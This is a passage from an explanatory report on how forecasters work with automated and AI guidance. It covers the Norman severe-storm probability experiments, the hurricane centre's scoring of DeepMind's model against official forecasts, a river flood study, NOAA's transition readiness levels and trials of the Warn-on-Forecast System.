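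According to the summary by Karstens and colleagues, automated probabilities showed potential to be more reliable than human-made ones and to cover less false alarm area, which is the area forecast to be under threat where nothing happened. The human-made probabilities did better on the traditional warning scores.

Those scores depend on the threshold at which a probability counts as a warning. Suppose that a plume covers 1,000 square kilometres at 10% or more but only 300 at 50% or more, and that hail falls where the forecast was 30%. With a 10% threshold, the forecast is a hit with a large false alarm area. Raising the threshold to 50% limits the false alarm area to at most 300 square kilometres but turns the hit into a miss. The 2014 forecasts followed this pattern, and the main paper attributes the drop in traditional scores at higher thresholds to the scoring method. This explanation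 doesn't rule out a real human advantage, and six forecasters and two events are too few to settle whether there was one.

In 2017 researchers checked what the forecasters' changes had added. Nine forecasters issued 2,428 plumes over three replayed events with 41 reports of severe weather in total. The researchers scored each plume as issued, then again with the forecaster's changes removed. About 75% of the plumes as issued contained a report, compared with 70% of the automated versions. Probability of detection was about 0.6 for both at the time of the report.

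The small gain seems to have come entirely from making the outlines bigger. When the researchers removed only the extra margin that forecasters had added around storms, the figure fell to 69%. They did not measure how much false alarm area the margins added.

The automated version's score did not measure the algorithm alone either, because forecasters had already chosen which storms to issue plumes for and how long the plumes should last. Choosing is probably the harder part, because fewer than 1% of the objects that ProbSevere produced in spring 2015 belonged to storms with a report of severe weather. Its plumes caught about as many of the storms with reports as official warnings did. The test suggests that forecasters added little by redrawing outlines, but it does not show how much they added by choosing storms.

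### How long the tasks took

In 2014 forecasters usually needed 30 seconds to two minutes to create or update an object. Times were roughly a minute longer in 2016 and then fell again. Karstens and colleagues suggest that the faulty outline controls and two extra tasks slowed forecasters down in 2016. The 2017 version removed or simplified all three.

James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, studied the 2016 experiment more closely. Its nine forecasters worked in groups of three, with one forecaster each for tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and lightning, and swapped hazards each day. The researchers broke the creation of an object into elementary steps, such as setting the motion, drawing the probability trend and writing the discussion, and timed each step from screen recordings of nine sessions with replayed storms.

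| Per session | Severe thunderstorm | Tornado | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the forecaster worked on | 7.3 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| Updates issued | 21.5 | 9 | 21.5 |
| Average time per update | 163 s | 302.5 s | 189.2 s |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 58 minutes of work on thunderstorm objects, 45 on tornado objects and 68 on lightning objects, in sessions that lasted 90 to 120 minutes. This is a large share of a session, although not all of it was spent on the tool, because forecasters could look at radar while an object was open. Tornado forecasters spent more than 70 seconds on the probability trend and another 70 on deciding between a warning and a lesser advisory. For the other hazards, these steps took less than 20 and 15 seconds, respectively.

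Tornado objects had slower times than the others and were the only ones without automated drafts. The lack of automation may not explain the difference, because tornadoes are also more dangerous, develop faster and required the forecaster to target a much smaller area. A fair test would give some forecasters automated tornado drafts and others none, for the same storms.

### The NASA workload questionnaire

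After each session the forecasters filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental workload. It asks for a rating from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A low rating for performance means that the person felt successful. The person then compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so the usual overall score is:

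workload = Σ(rating × number of times chosen) / 15

A scale that someone chose five times counts for a third of that person's score, and one that they never chose counts for nothing.

Mental demand (64.9) and effort (63.1) had the highest average ratings, followed by physical demand (58.6), time pressure (49.5), frustration (38.5) and performance (25). James and colleagues give the overall average as 46.6 in their summary and 49.9 in their results. The unweighted average of the six ratings is 49.9, so 46.6 may be the weighted average.

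Workload depended on both the hazard and the weather:

| Replayed event | Severe thunderstorm | Tornado | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rotating storms with tornadoes | 39.2 | 72.1 | 57.5 |
| Merging rotating storms with tornadoes | 44.8 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| Many scattered, short-lived storms | 48.1 | 39.8 | 38.9 |

For severe thunderstorms, workload was highest when the storms were scattered. This fits the forecasters' comments that the automation often tracked such storms badly, forcing them to take over. But each result appears to come from only three people, one from each week, and individual scores varied widely.

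The forecasters' comments are more informative than the averages. They said the automated objects drew their attention to the right storms and saved time when the tracking was good. Their workload rose when the tracking was poor, when they had many objects to watch and when they had to learn how the automation behaved. They said they could comfortably manage four or five objects at once, as the 2014 forecasters had found. They also complained about the tool itself, including how much clicking it took and how hard it was to find the same place on two separate screens.

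Probabilities were also new to forecasters, who were used to deciding only whether to warn. In the 2016 tool, they entered a probability and, separately, their confidence from low to high. They tended to treat these as the same thing. When the two conflicted, as with a low probability and high confidence, the people who received the forecast were often confused. The researchers merged the two ratings in 2017.

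James and colleagues conclude that the workload was manageable, partly because it was close to the average in a review of 237 publications that used the questionnaire. Those publications covered many other kinds of work, so the comparison is of little use for judging a forecasting workload. Ratings from the same forecasters using their normal warning software would have been more useful, but the 2016 experiment did not collect any.

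### Alerts for the forecaster

If software handles most storms, a forecaster may not notice when one needs attention. In spring 2023 the testbed tried a notification system that alerted forecasters when the automated probability for a storm rose rapidly or when they had not updated an object for some time (Calhoun, Campbell and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Hazard Information and Threats-in-Motion*). The forecasters were also producing ordinary yes-or-no warnings that moved with the storm, so they had more to keep up to date than in the earlier experiments.

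The researchers had also made the automated objects steadier and measured how this affected workload. Their published summary includes no figures for workload or the notifications. It describes the notifications as relatively unobtrusive, which matters because the Earth Networks alerts had annoyed forecasters by cluttering the screen. The more important numbers would be how many alerts led to a useful change, how many interrupted the forecaster needlessly, and how many storms became dangerous without an alert.

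A more recent document, *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025), reports that forecasters have used the guidance to follow storm trends and to help decide on warnings. Even after a decade of experiments, it says only that PHI "shows promise" for making warnings more consistent and accurate.

### Emergency managers and a broadcaster in other rooms

From 2015 the researchers also invited emergency managers, the officials who organise the local response to disasters, to make simulated decisions from the forecasts as they arrived. They added broadcasters in 2016. LaDue, Karstens and colleagues describe that year's arrangement in *Temporal and Spatial Aspects of Emergency Manager Use*. Nine forecasters, 11 emergency managers and three broadcasters took part over three weeks. The forecasters worked in one room and the emergency managers in another. A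 broadcaster ran a mock television station in a third room, and its live programme played in the other two. A coordinator passed messages between the groups through a chat system.

Feedback from emergency managers soon changed the design of the forecasts. In 2015 they received probabilities without warnings. They explained that their written plans tied certain actions to an official warning, and they tried to work out from the probabilities whether one would have existed. The researchers brought warnings back in 2016 and asked forecasters to choose the probability that would mark the edge of the warning area. This caused new problems. In one example, an 80% threshold produced a small warning area well ahead of the storm, and the warning did not take effect until 25 minutes after the forecaster issued it. In 2017 the whole plume became the warning area.

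Having an audience also affected how the forecasters worked. In 2014, when nobody received the forecasts, forecasters created objects faster as the week went on. In later years they did not get faster, but they wrote longer discussions. At the end of the 2017 experiment, all six emergency managers rated the discussion 10 out of 10 for importance. Expected arrival time ranked second and the forecaster's confidence third, while the items labelled as probabilities ranked fifth and sixth. One participant in the earlier sessions said the discussion "either defends or discounts the probability".

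The ratings show that emergency managers badly wanted an explanation. Karstens and colleagues also take them as a sign that forecasters have an irreplaceable role. But the experiment could not establish that a person had to write the explanation, because it gave the managers no good machine-written one for comparison.

One replay showed how a decision can go wrong after the forecaster has issued a forecast. On 31 March 2016 the official warning for a storm near Huntsville, Alabama, cited a tornado confirmed by law enforcement. The report came from Twitter, and the photograph behind it did not show a tornado. By the third week the researchers knew enough about the event to simulate it as it had happened. In the simulation, a county emergency manager passed on a report of a tornado in the town of Ardmore at 7:33 and announced a minute later that the sirens were sounding. At 7:37 the group learned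 that the police had been repeating what they saw on Twitter. The forecaster had issued only two warnings during the event and otherwise used a lower-level advisory. A score based only on those warnings would not have included the false alarm from the town's sirens.

NSSL's *PHI Prototype Week 2 off to Busy Start* (2016) describes how the groups also worked on live weather. On 24 May 2016 a storm near Dodge City, Kansas, produced several tornadoes, and the researchers gave the emergency managers and the broadcaster imaginary posts in the area. The forecasters struggled to keep their tornado objects up to date as one area of rotation after another formed and decayed. But the emergency managers greatly appreciated the small, precise threat areas, which helped them coordinate simulated search and rescue. The feature that helped the users most therefore also took the forecasters the most work,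 and a trial of only one group would have missed either the benefit or the workload.

LaDue and colleagues say that pressure from the other rooms helped offset the feeling that nobody would die if a forecast was wrong. But each person's decision changed what the others saw and did next, so the researchers could not easily compare decisions about the same storm from one week to another. In a statistical test of the whole chain, the 23 participants would count as only three independent teams. The sessions also included no members of the public, who might have ignored the sirens.

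## Comparing human forecasts with AI alone: hurricanes and river floods

The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts and those of the main models on the same storms, so it has the AI-alone score that most of the Norman experiments lacked. In 2025 its forecasters began to use AI models in real time. The best of these, from Google DeepMind, predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts at most lead times, even though the forecasters could usually see its output before issuing their forecasts. The forecasters predicted storms' strength about as well as the model in the Atlantic and better in the eastern Pacific.

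### How the centre scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the centre forecasts the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and strength, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, score the forecasts against that record. The track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). The intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind, in knots, regardless of which was higher.

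Some storms are much easier to predict than others, so the centre also compares each error with that of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline uses only the storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline error 190.6, so the skill was 72%. Adjusting for the baseline can change how a season's forecasts are judged. Official Atlantic intensity errors at three to five days were 41–50% above their five-year average, but skill rose because many storms strengthened very quickly, which increased the baseline errors even more.

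The centre uses a stricter rule to compare models, counting only forecasts that every model in the table made for the same storms at the same times. DeepMind's model was not available for the first five eastern Pacific storms of 2025, so the comparison excludes them. The official five-day track error in that ocean averaged 100.2 nautical miles over all 67 forecasts, but 111.9 over the 49 that every model shared. The 18 omitted forecasts must therefore have averaged about 68. DeepMind's average over the shared forecasts was 87.3. Comparing that with 100.2 instead of 111.9 would have roughly halved its apparent advantage, because the full official average included some easier forecasts.

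A forecast based on conditions at 12:00 goes out at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the US GFS model isn't ready until about 16:00. Scoring forecasters against a run they could not have seen would be unfair. The centre instead takes the 06:00 run and shifts it so that its predicted storm position for 12:00 matches the forecasters' estimate of where the storm was at that time. The "AI alone" score therefore depends on a little human work.

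### Track errors in 2025

The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. HCCA is a consensus, meaning that it automatically combines several models, weighting them by past performance and correcting their known biases. The European model is ECMWF's physics-based one, and it was the best single physics model in almost every row.

| Ocean and hours ahead | Official | DeepMind | European model | HCCA | Forecasts |
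|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 52.5 | 135 |
| Atlantic, 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 87.4 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 118.4 | 78 |
| Atlantic, 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 162.4 | 59 |
| E. Pacific, 24 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 26.3 | 157 |
| E. Pacific, 48 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 116 |
| E. Pacific, 72 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 57.3 | 87 |
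| E. Pacific, 96 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 | 81.5 | 66 |
| E. Pacific, 120 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 121.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's model had a lower error than the official forecast in 13 of 16 cases (eight lead times in each ocean). In the Atlantic, its errors were 15–18% lower than the official ones from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues call its Atlantic advantage slight, which seems too modest. In the Pacific, its advantage was largest at four days (27%) and five days (22%).

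The official forecasts were still very good, and they improved on most of the guidance the forecasters used, though not on the best of it. They beat every physics model in the table and the consensus in most rows. In the eastern Pacific, they set accuracy records at every lead time from 24 hours on.

Google DeepMind (2026) claims that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives forecasters an extra day. The centre's figures support this if "earlier models" means physics models. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day error was 66.5 nautical miles and the European model's two-day error was 65.2. The consensus had an error of 66.3 there at 60 hours, so DeepMind's gain over the consensus was about half a day.

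Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm share most of their errors, and the Atlantic comparison covers at most 11 storms. The small Atlantic differences at four and five days could therefore easily reverse in another season.

### Intensity errors in 2025

The forecasters did better on intensity. The physics model here is HAFS-A, one of two versions of a specialised US hurricane model, because the European model had almost no skill at forecasting intensity. Errors are in knots (1 knot is 1.15 mph).

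| Ocean and hours ahead | Official | DeepMind | HAFS-A | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Atlantic, 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Atlantic, 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| Atlantic, 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| E. Pacific, 24 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| E. Pacific, 48 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| E. Pacific, 72 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
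| E. Pacific, 120 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 14.1 |

DeepMind's model beat the official intensity forecast in only three of the 16 cases, all in the Atlantic, and by less than one knot each time. In the Pacific, the forecasters did better than the model at every lead time. Whether people improve on the AI therefore depends on the part of the forecast. This is consistent with the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner.

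### Provisional results for 2026

The centre published its report on 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its scores for 2026 will probably appear next spring. Until then, the main figures are provisional ones from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports his results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both.

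Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the company HurriLab. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the European and US physics ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late and too far west.

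HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at the hurricane centre, so HurriLab isn't a disinterested source. Its main score ranks sets of forecasts against each other, whereas the official forecast is a single track. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the official forecast of Isaias's strength did better than DeepMind's.

One storm is weak evidence, and there were few others in the Atlantic in 2026. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The Pacific was busier than usual, so Pacific storms probably account for most of the combined averages. Lowry, who also writes Local 10's reports, says that DeepMind was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both oceans after Isaias. But the season figures again came from Franklin, so the two accounts are not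 independent.

### Why these scores give no uplift figure

The forecasters whose track forecasts were less accurate than those of DeepMind's model were also using the model. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that 2025 was a year of experimentation, in which the National Hurricane Center tested the new models, then added them to its guidance as forecasters gained experience. By August 2026, using them was routine enough that the centre described its track for the storm Iselle as lying between HCCA and the DeepMind average.

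The centre therefore has a score for people with AI (T) and one for AI alone (A), but none for people without AI (H), so nobody can calculate uplift. Complementarity subtracts the better of H and A, so it can never be greater than T − A, and that is enough to settle some cases. Counting errors as negative scores, the Pacific figures for track at five days are:

T − A = −111.9 − (−87.3) = −24.6

Complementarity was at most −24.6 nautical miles, however well the forecasters would have done without AI. The AI may still have helped them a great deal. If their average error without it would have been 130 nautical miles, the uplift was about 18 nautical miles, even though the team did much worse than the model. A lead over the model is less conclusive. The forecasters beat DeepMind's model by 2.4 knots on Pacific intensity at three days, but that counts as complementarity only if they would have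 done worse without the model.

Comparing seasons before and after the AI arrived would give confusing estimates of uplift. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that official Atlantic track errors were at record lows at every lead time in 2024, the year before forecasters had the new models. In 2025 they set no records in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific they set record lows at most lead times. Taken at face value, these results would mean that AI made forecasters worse in the Atlantic and better in the eastern Pacific. Adjusting for baseline errors helps only partly. In the centre's study of 1990 to 2009, baseline errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours but only 23% at five days.

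The 2025 Atlantic track forecasts give one weak hint that AI guidance improved human forecasting. Over 2023–2025 as a whole, official forecasts were about as skilful as the consensus models. In 2025 alone, they were clearly better than one of these, TVCA, with an error of 49.2 nautical miles at 48 hours against 60.1. The new AI guidance may have helped forecasters beat TVCA. But some of the models behind the consensus may also have been unusually inaccurate that year, as the GFS certainly was, with a five-day Atlantic error of 362.3 nautical miles. Telling these explanations apart would require a second group of forecasters working on the same storms without AI.

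### Choosing the best model afterwards

Comparing forecasters with the best AI model is slightly unfair to the forecasters if that model is chosen after the season ends, because they have to decide which guidance to trust while a storm is still at sea. The more models there are, the more luck will inflate the best one's score.

Suppose that ten models are equally good, with a true average error of 50 nautical miles, and that luck moves each one's seasonal average up or down independently with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of ten such averages will typically be about 1.54 standard deviations below the true value:

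50 − 1.54 × 4 ≈ 43.8

So the "best" model would appear 12% better than the others without being any better. The effect is probably smaller, but still present, among real models, because they forecast the same storms and share some of their errors.

Choosing the best model separately at each lead time makes the problem worse. For Pacific intensity in 2025, at least one model or consensus beat the official forecast at five of the eight lead times, but no single one beat it at more than three. Combining the best performers would create a baseline that no forecaster could have followed, because nobody knew in advance which would do best at each lead time.

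A model's measured performance also depends on which quantity is scored. ECMWF's AI model beat the official track forecasts in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. A forecaster who decided in June to follow "the AI" could have ended up with either model. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. A new season will be a harder test, because the 2025 season had also exposed the fault.

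Past tests would have been only a rough guide to DeepMind's live performance as well. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) cites a study of storms from 2023 and 2024 in which a DeepMind model had an average five-day track error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics ensemble, an advantage of 38%. In live use in 2025, the five-day advantage over ECMWF's single physics model was 36% in the eastern Pacific and less than 1% in the Atlantic. The 2025 results are not directly comparable with the earlier study because the ECMWF models and the oceans differ.

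A fairer method is to choose the model for comparison before the season starts. For 2025, the natural choice would have been a consensus such as HCCA, and the official forecasts beat it on Atlantic tracks at every lead time except five days. Evidence for DeepMind's model emerged only during the season. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported in late August that the model had given the best forecasts of Erin's track and intensity for the first three days.

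By June 2026 anyone could have named DeepMind's model as the likely leader, so the second season is much more important than the first. If Franklin's provisional figures hold, the model's lead in track forecasts cannot be explained by choosing it in hindsight. But Google has upgraded the model since 2025, so the second season tests the current system more than the version that won that year.

### River forecasts in California and Nevada

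*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result for river floods. It compared machine-learning models with the real forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters run conventional river models and adjust the results using their knowledge of the river and of likely faults in the data. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* contrasts this approach with a system in which people only supervise an automatic forecast and step in when necessary.

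The comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead. Tran and colleagues report that the human-guided system consistently did better than the machine-learning models, both at general forecasts and at flood alerts. According to Eos, however, the models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly after that.

The machine-learning models received the weather that actually occurred, while the river forecasters had to rely on biased weather forecasts. Knowing how much rain will fall over the next four days is a large advantage, so it is striking that the models still lost. Picking the best machine-learning model in hindsight could also only have made its performance look better.

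Even so, the result doesn't show how much people contributed, because the winning system combined forecasters with conventional models and its advantage could come from either. Forecasters may also have had information that the machine-learning models lacked, such as planned releases from dams. To measure what the forecasters added, researchers would need to score the same conventional models without the forecasters' adjustments. Tran and colleagues call human expertise irreplaceable, but a comparison of two whole systems can't support that claim.

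The river study and the hurricane scores also lack different parts of the full comparison. The experiment with storm outlooks in 2022 lacked a third:

| Comparison | People without the AI | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm outlooks, 2022 | Scored | Not scored | Scored |
| Hurricanes, 2025 | Not scored | Scored | Scored |
| Rivers, 2012–2022 | Scored | Scored | Not scored |

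The river forecasters did better than the machine-learning models. Using those models as guidance might have improved their forecasts further, or made them worse if they had trusted the models on days when the models were wrong.

### Reasons to keep forecasters

Average error is not the only thing that matters in a hurricane forecast. Most storms are fairly routine, and a model that does well on them may fail on the few that cause the worst damage. The hurricane centre therefore looks separately at rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. In the Atlantic in 2025 there were 23 such episodes, and they accounted for about 10% of forecasts. The centre measures performance on them with the critical success index:

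critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–2025, official forecasts had a higher index and a higher probability of detection (POD) than the models in both oceans. This is evidence that forecasters help with rare events, but the comparison is mostly with older guidance and provides little evidence about DeepMind's model, which arrived only in 2025. Google DeepMind says that its model helped the centre predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica in October 2025. Forecasters also miss such events. For example, they underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it reached Mexico.

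Another argument is that human forecasts are more consistent. A model's track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and a county cannot easily reverse an evacuation order six hours later. Forecasters move their track gradually and, as Local 10 notes, accept some loss of accuracy in return. From 2023 to 2025, official four- and five-day forecasts changed less between updates than those of the leading physics models and HCCA.

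DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped around. Franklin judged that the official forecast got close to the final track sooner and had steadier timing, which an average error would not show. A computer could also smooth a jumpy forecast by averaging its last few runs. Before crediting the human forecasters with consistency, it would be worth checking whether a smoothed version of DeepMind's forecast was just as steady as the official one and still had a lower average error.

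Gradual adjustment can also hurt a forecast when the model is right. EconoTimes reports that on the morning of 7 October, about 58 hours before Isaias made landfall, the centre moved its forecast track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's. The move was probably in the right direction but too small. The forecasters still acted on the AI's track without fully adopting it, issuing coastal watches partly because the models with more easterly tracks showed a stronger and faster storm.

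There is less evidence for the value of human communication. Brennan told Meszaros that forecasters turn a hurricane forecast into a description of the hazards, which is what people need to know. This is plausible, and the emergency managers in the Norman experiments valued the forecaster's written explanation most. But the track and intensity scores don't measure whether people evacuate at the right time, and no one has compared how well people respond to human and automatic explanations of the same hurricane.

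Even if these arguments are right, forecasters could issue DeepMind's track unless they had a specific reason to doubt it, and spend the time saved on forecasting intensity and surge and explaining the forecast. But this might not work better, because forecasters who rarely change a track might become slower to notice when it is wrong.

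## From trial to routine use in weather services

The National Hurricane Center went from experimenting with AI models to using them routinely in little more than a year. Other weather tools have taken much longer. Researchers designed the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) between 2010 and 2016, and it was still in a demonstration phase in April 2026. Part of the delay comes from money and organisation, but some problems appear only when forecasters use a tool on real shifts.

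### NOAA's readiness levels

NOAA tracks projects from research to routine use with nine readiness levels adapted from a NASA scale. Its *Policy on Research and Development Transitions* (2016) defines the levels, and its *NAO 216-105B Procedural Handbook* (2017) describes the evidence for each in more detail. The agency's latest annual report on transitions still relies on this policy.

| Level | What the project must have achieved |
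|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic research, then research directed at a specific need |
| 3 | A proof of concept |
| 4 | A successful evaluation in a laboratory or similar setting |
| 5 | A successful evaluation of a prototype in a relevant environment, against targets fixed in advance |
| 6 | A demonstration in a test environment that includes the critical parts of the real one |
| 7 | A demonstration in an operational or near-operational environment |
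| 8 | A finished tool that works as expected in the user's own environment, with training and documentation complete and the user's approval |
| 9 | Routine use |

Projects often need a testbed at readiness level 6, and testbeds remain useful at level 7. A project's overall level is that of its least mature part, so a project with an accurate AI model and an untested display is only as ready as the display. Some projects skip levels.

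None of the levels requires evidence of uplift. A tool can reach level 9 if it works as expected and its users approve of it, even if nobody has compared forecasters with and without it. Individual projects can set a stricter standard in their own acceptance criteria.

### Who decides, and what can stop a transition

NOAA recommends that a project have a transition plan before it goes beyond level 4. The plan is an agreement between the researchers and the future users, and it includes a schedule, a budget and the criteria for accepting the tool. The budget should cover staff training and the cost of keeping the old capability running during the changeover.

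The assistant administrators, who head NOAA's main branches, decide whether a project needs a written plan based on its risk, cost, novelty and possible effect on society. They or their delegates must approve the plan. The National Severe Storms Laboratory and the National Weather Service belong to different branches, so a plan to move a tool from one to the other needs approval from both branches.

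A project can stop at any level. Managers review it at agreed decision points, and if it has missed its targets, they look for the cause and try to fix the problem. If that fails, or if the tool is no longer needed, NOAA can end the project or hand it to an outside partner. The handbook's template includes an optional clause that lets either side withdraw with 60 days' written notice. Cost can also stop a project. By level 4, the project should have an estimate of its lifetime costs, including maintenance, and by level 8 the future user is probably supplying most of the resources.

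The *Fiscal Year 2025 NOAA Annual Transition Report* (Geddes, Bukvich and colleagues, 2025) counts 253 projects that reached their intended use in the year to September 2025. This total is a poor guide to how much forecasters use new tools, because it includes small code updates and the figures come from the offices that did the research, not those that adopted the results.

### What each stage can reveal

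Moving a tool closer to real work exposes problems that earlier tests tend to miss. Gagne, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons Learned from Building Real-Time Machine Learning Testbeds for AI2ES* that priorities and constraints change significantly when a machine-learning system starts running live, and that overall statistics can hide problems.

| Stage | What it can newly reveal | What it tends to miss |
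|---|---|---|
| Scoring on past data | Errors in many kinds of weather | Late data and the way people use the output |
| Replay with forecasters | Misunderstandings and overload in difficult cases | Unexpected delays and other duties |
| Live testbed | Late or missing data and ordinary days | Night shifts, a full workload and rare events |
| Trial on real shifts | Night work, interruptions and conflicts with deadlines | Many rare events and the effects of long-term dependence |
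| Routine use | Rare events, gradual changes and public reactions | What would have happened without the tool |

Rare events are difficult for any short trial. If a problem arises on a fraction p of days, and each day is independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in n days is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem arises on 1% of days, a 25-day experiment has a 22% chance of including it. A 180-day trial has an 84% chance, and four years would include about 15 such days. Weather is also seasonal, so even a long winter trial may reveal nothing about summer thunderstorms.

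### WoFS at the flash-flood desk

In 2019 and 2020, forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center tried WoFS on real shifts. They watched for flash floods across the United States and issued bulletins to local offices when flooding was likely within six hours. *The NOAA Weather Prediction Center's Use and Evaluation of Experimental Warn-on-Forecast System* (Wilson, Yussouf and colleagues, 2023) covers 67 events between May and September of those years. Twelve forecasters completed 85 surveys towards the end of their shifts. They had issued at least one bulletin in 45 of these cases and none in 37, and the other three were unclear.

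| Reported effect of WoFS | Workload | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Increased greatly | 6 | 20 |
| Increased slightly | 49 | 44 |
| Stayed the same | 30 | 16 |
| Decreased slightly | 0 | 5 |

Forecasters said the extra work came mainly from examining WoFS, comparing it with observations and other models, and picking out trends across successive runs. Some comparisons meant switching between platforms. Timing could also add to the work, because a new forecast started every hour and took about 40 minutes to arrive in full, sometimes while the forecaster was busy with a bulletin. When busy, some forecasters looked at only a few WoFS products. Practice reduced the extra work, an effect that a one-week testbed visit might not have shown.

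The trial also covered night shifts, while the spring experiments in Norman take place during the day. On the night of 26–27 July 2019, a forecaster used WoFS in deciding not to issue a bulletin for storms in the Southwest, but still told the Albuquerque office that flooding was possible. New WoFS runs stopped at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so forecasters had no fresh guidance from it for the rest of the night.

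The increase in confidence is harder to interpret. Forecasters became more confident when successive WoFS runs agreed, but runs of the same model can repeat the same mistake. They also reported larger increases when they thought WoFS had performed well. They had already seen much of the weather when they answered, so hindsight may explain part of this link. Two forecasters, both official collaborators on the project, completed 59 of the 85 surveys.

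The trial did not show whether WoFS improved decisions. Wilson and colleagues say that a control group was impossible in real-time work, but this seems too pessimistic. WoFS was experimental and, outside the spring experiment, ran on request, so the centre could have chosen at random which suitable days to run it without taking away any established guidance. Randomised trials of AI in breast screening have used control groups in live service. The bigger obstacle was probably that the centre had no objective scores for its bulletins.

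In October 2024 the National Weather Service began a larger WoFS demonstration. By July 2025 the forecasts were running on a NOAA platform instead of the laboratory's prototype. Earlier tests had often focused on spring storms in the central and eastern United States. The demonstration added other seasons and hazards such as tropical cyclones and wildfires. It also included 100 consecutive hours of forecasts during a severe weather outbreak in spring 2025, a much longer test than a day in the testbed.

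Geddes and colleagues describe a case from March 2025 in which forecasters used WoFS to alert officials in Carter County, Missouri, about two hours before a tornado struck. The number of people in a community shelter rose from four to 125. Like the tornado warning that used phased array radar at Caney, this is a success story chosen after the outcome was known. A record of every early alert would also show how often people went to shelters unnecessarily.

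The developers did not expect a quick transition. In 2020, *User-Focused Research to Build a Better Warn-on-Forecast System* gave 2030 as an example of when WoFS might become part of the weather service's forecasting system.

### Intensity forecasts at the Storm Prediction Center

Forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center produce its new intensity forecasts themselves, so the centre was testing a new task instead of an AI tool. A conditional intensity forecast describes how strong a hazard is likely to be if it occurs, which an outlook's probabilities do not show. A day with many moderate gusts can have a high probability and a low intensity, while a day with one or two violent storms can have the reverse.

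Participants first drew these forecasts in the 2019 spring experiment. According to the National Weather Service, the centre's forecasters then produced them internally for more than four years from late 2021. Before the forecasts became public, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 25-26* (2025) announced a related change to the centre's public short-term discussions of developing storms, which would include the most probable peak intensity from about 25 March 2025.

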